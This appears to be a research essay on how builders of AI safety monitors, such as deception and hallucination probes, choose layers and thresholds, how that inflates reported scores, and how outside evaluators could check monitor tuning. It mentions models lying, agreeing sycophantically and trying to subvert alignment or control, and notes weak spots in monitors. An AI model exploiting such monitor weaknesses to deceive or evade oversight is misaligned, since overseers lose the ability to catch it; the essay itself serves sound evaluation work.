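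In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 hallucination detectors, including their own probes. Before seeing any results, they chose to probe layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of each model's depth, using the same fractions for all 12 models. They fixed the remaining probe settings before opening the test parts of the two datasets whose prompts did not contain the answers. On one of these, HaluBench, the best probes had an AUROC of about 0.91. On the other, RAGTruth, all 22 detectors had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

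These RAGTruth scores are far below the 0.73 to 0.80 that Dubanowska and colleagues measured for detectors on the same collection. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their sample as news and question answering, so it may have lacked the business descriptions that had made detection look easy. Freezing the settings is probably not the main reason for the gap.

The sample was also small. It had 500 replies, 153 of them in the smaller class, so a held-out fifth would contain about 31 examples of one class and 69 of the other. At that size, the standard error of a useless detector's AUROC is 0.063, and the best of 22 independent useless detectors would reach about 0.62 by luck. Hussain and Kantarcioglu could have reported such a lucky score but did not find one, perhaps because the detectors make similar mistakes. But a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 would still score 0.57 or less about one time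 in ten, so the result rules out strong detectors more convincingly than weak ones.

The paper states that the choice of layers came before any results, but it supports that choice with measurements, including an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Both can be true if the measurements came later as a check, but readers cannot verify the order without a dated plan.

If the frozen monitor does badly, the builder can study its mistakes and improve it, but the test set then becomes source data for the next version. If the behaviours are staged, the builder can generate new scenarios to replace it. Someone who finds a bug after the test should fix it and publish the results from before and after the fix, as did the researcher who compared two ways of averaging tokens. Algorithms such as Thresholdout allow controlled reuse of a test set, but they need far more examples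 than most monitor tests have.

### What to report

Readers may be unable to judge a score even when it is reported honestly. The following invented report for a deception probe contains the information they would need.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Settings tried | 32 layers × 4 ways of combining tokens × 3 penalties = 384, plus two abandoned instruction pairs |
| Data behind each choice | Layer, tokens, penalty and direction: instructed lies. Threshold: 1,000 ordinary replies |
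| Scores for all layers | One curve for source data and one for target data |
| Score with source-chosen settings | AUROC 0.71 |
| Score with oracle settings | AUROC 0.80, a gap of 0.09 |
| 95% interval for the source-chosen score | 0.52 to 0.80, with the search repeated |
| Result at the locked threshold | Caught 12 of 38 lies (32%); flagged 24 of 1,000 new harmless replies (2.4%, against a target of 1%) |

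When builders report the number of settings, they should include those they abandoned or took from earlier work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* copies its penalty on large weights from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and uses their role-play data as one of its tests. The copied value probably makes little difference to the result, but readers can consider whether it does only because the paper mentions where the value came from.

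The same paper shows why scores for all layers are worth reporting. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 tied at exactly 1.000. The researchers used layer 12 because their rule was to choose the earliest layer in a tie. AUROC peaked at 0.949 in layer 20 for high-stakes conversations, and at 0.940 in layer 19 for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. A paper that listed only the three chosen layers would hide that layers 11 to 20 did almost equally well on the deception training data.

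Reporting a separate score for each test set matters for a similar reason. The paper's best deception probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on 54 examples built much like the training data, with identical replies after different system prompts. The best score was only 0.706 on 742 role-play examples, where the reply itself was honest or deceptive. Each score is the best of five probes on that test, so both include a little selection bias, but the paper also reports the other four.

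Most published intervals leave out the search. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test examples with replacement and recalculates the score each time. If the monitor stays fixed throughout, the interval shows how the score might vary with other test examples. It does not show how the score might vary if slightly different source data had led to another layer. To include this, the builder has to repeat the search:

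1. Draw scenarios with replacement from the source data.
2. Run the whole search on them and train the winning monitor.
3. Draw scenarios with replacement from the target data and score that monitor.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In step 2, copies of the same scenario must go into the same fold, or the search will train and validate on identical examples.

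The invented interval of 0.52 to 0.80 assumes that the search picks a layer with a true AUROC of 0.71 in 70% of repetitions and one with 0.59 in the other 30%, and that the target sample adds a standard error of 0.05. An interval for the first layer alone would run from 0.61 to 0.81. Repeating the search lowers the bottom by 0.09, because the search sometimes picks the worse layer, but barely changes the top. Repeating an oracle search would still inflate the estimate, because each repetition would use the target labels again.

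The last row of the report matters most to an operator. The builder should give counts as well as percentages, and the measured false positive rate as well as the intended one. Even a certified threshold needs its measured rate compared with the intended one, because the guarantee covers only harmless data similar to the data used to set the threshold.

### When source data pick a bad setting

Choosing a monitor's settings on source data can make a good monitor look poor. On a role-playing test, von Klinski and colleagues' instruction probe scored lower when it read layer 4, which was chosen on source data, than when it read layer 22. A developer who saw only the lower score might abandon a useful method because of a bad rule for choosing layers.

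The best way to report results is to give the source-chosen score and the oracle score as a range. The lower figure estimates what a builder could achieve now, using the source data and the stated rule. The higher figure estimates what the same kind of monitor could achieve if someone found a better way to choose its settings. A developer deciding whether to rely on the monitor should use the lower figure, while a researcher deciding whether the method deserves more work can reasonably look at the higher one.

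To keep luck out of the higher figure, the builder can choose the settings on half of the target scenarios, score them on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Each end of the range needs its own margin of error, because the range is not a confidence interval. The figure expected to be lower can also turn out higher. For example, averaged over all five tests, the instruction probe did slightly better at layer 4 than at layer 22. In that case, the builder should look for better training data instead of a better layer.

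Sometimes several settings tie for the best score on the source data, so picking one of them is arbitrary. The builder can instead report the target scores of all the tied settings. In the study of spontaneous deception, five layers scored perfectly on instructed lies, but their target scores ranged from 50% to 87%. Reporting that range would show that the builder needs harder source examples to separate the layers.

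Comparing scores from different studies can be misleading. The newer paper's role-play score of 0.706 came from a model with 8 billion parameters and a layer chosen on training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on the same data with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the newer paper suggests that model size explains the difference. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also used role-played lies to choose their layer, so part of the gap may come from having information about the target data. That advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the newer paper's score on high-stakes conversations was also about 0.2 below that of a large-model probe by McKenzie and colleagues, who had chosen their layer by cross-validation on training data.

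### Test sets that outsiders hold

A reader cannot verify that a builder opened the test set only once, but an outside group that holds the test set can enforce this limit. Cooney and colleagues describe a version of this arrangement in which a red team builds situations where models lie and a blue team tries to catch the lies at an acceptable false positive rate. If the red team keeps its examples secret, the blue team is limited to source-only access.

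A secret test set can still favour one type of monitor. To show that a model is lying, the red team has to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore contains only lies that someone can detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues verified the hidden beliefs of their trained models by reading the models' written reasoning. The judge that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors. The researchers attribute part of this lead to their verification method.

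AI companies have begun to give outsiders more access, though mostly for other purposes. Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026 cover how to design, run and report safety evaluations, which the company defines as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. These evaluations test whether the model did the right thing with a given input. The definition doesn't cover how a builder chose a separate monitor's layer or threshold, although Anthropic's reminder that AI evaluations are easy to game applies to monitors too.

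An outside review of monitoring is of limited use if the reviewers see only the company's report, because they can't tell which examples were used to set a threshold unless the company recorded this there. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

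In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about Anthropic's systems and what the company understands. METR will publish its risk assessments. The arrangement is broad enough to include the tuning of monitors if METR chooses to examine it.

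OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four outside groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring systems, alignment and safeguards among the things the groups will evaluate. According to the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can receive training and evaluation data, source code and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

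Neither company's programme has a stated aim of checking how the company tuned its monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction if monitoring matters most for those models.

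Two of the other assessments are more relevant here. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to subvert their alignment or control, including whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Any such failures would be valuable test examples, because nobody could tune the monitors on them until METR hands them over.

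Mowshowitz reports that METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, this time of the monitors themselves, after an earlier exercise that stress-tested them. The second assessment would be a good time to check how the monitors were tuned. With access to the monitoring systems and the evaluation data, the assessors could list the examples OpenAI used to choose each prompt and threshold, list the examples used to calculate each reported detection rate, and count how many examples, scenarios and behaviours appear on both lists.
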